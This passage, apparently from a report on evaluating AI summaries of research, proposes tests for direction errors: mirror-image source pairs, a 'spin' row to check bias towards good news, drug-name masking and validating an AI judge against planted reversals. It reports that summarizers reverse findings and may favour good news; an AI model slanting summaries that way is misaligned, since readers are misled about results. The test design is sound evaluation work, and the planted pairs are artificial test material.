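| Net loss narrowed from $(30) million to $(12) million | Net loss widened from $(12) million to $(30) million | A level confused with a change |
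| Revenue rose from $100 million to $104 million | Revenue fell from $104 million to $100 million | Swapped years |

The third row can be used to measure spin. Both versions are null results, but the first leans slightly towards a benefit and the second towards a harm. If a model wrongly reports a benefit from the first more often than a harm from the second, its errors are biased towards good news.

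Making the mirror image of a source means changing every related number, table and sentence, as well as swapping "fell" for "rose". Otherwise, the source will contradict itself and either answer will be defensible. The test should also include uncertain findings, because the model in *MS²* made most of its direction errors on them.

Researchers could run each pair twice, once with the real drug name and once with "treatment A", to separate errors caused by the model's prior associations with the drug from simple misreading. More reversals with the real name would suggest that those associations contribute to the errors.

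The rewording test for metrics is also useful for checking direction. Rewording a source without changing its meaning should not change the direction that the summarizer or the grader gives. People have to check the rewrites, since GPT-4o reversed several claims in the earlier stress test.

To grade summaries, people could label the direction in the source and in the summary separately, as the annotators of the Cochrane summaries did. If there are thousands of claims, an AI judge will probably have to check them first. Before using the judge, researchers should measure how many planted reversals it misses and how many correct summaries it flags. People would then read every claim it flags.

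The results should be in a table like the one from *MS²*, with a row for each state of the source and a column for each state of the summary. Wrong magnitudes and omissions need their own counts. Splitting the results by how favourable the outcome was, and separately by whether it was expected, would show whether the errors favour good news or the accepted view.
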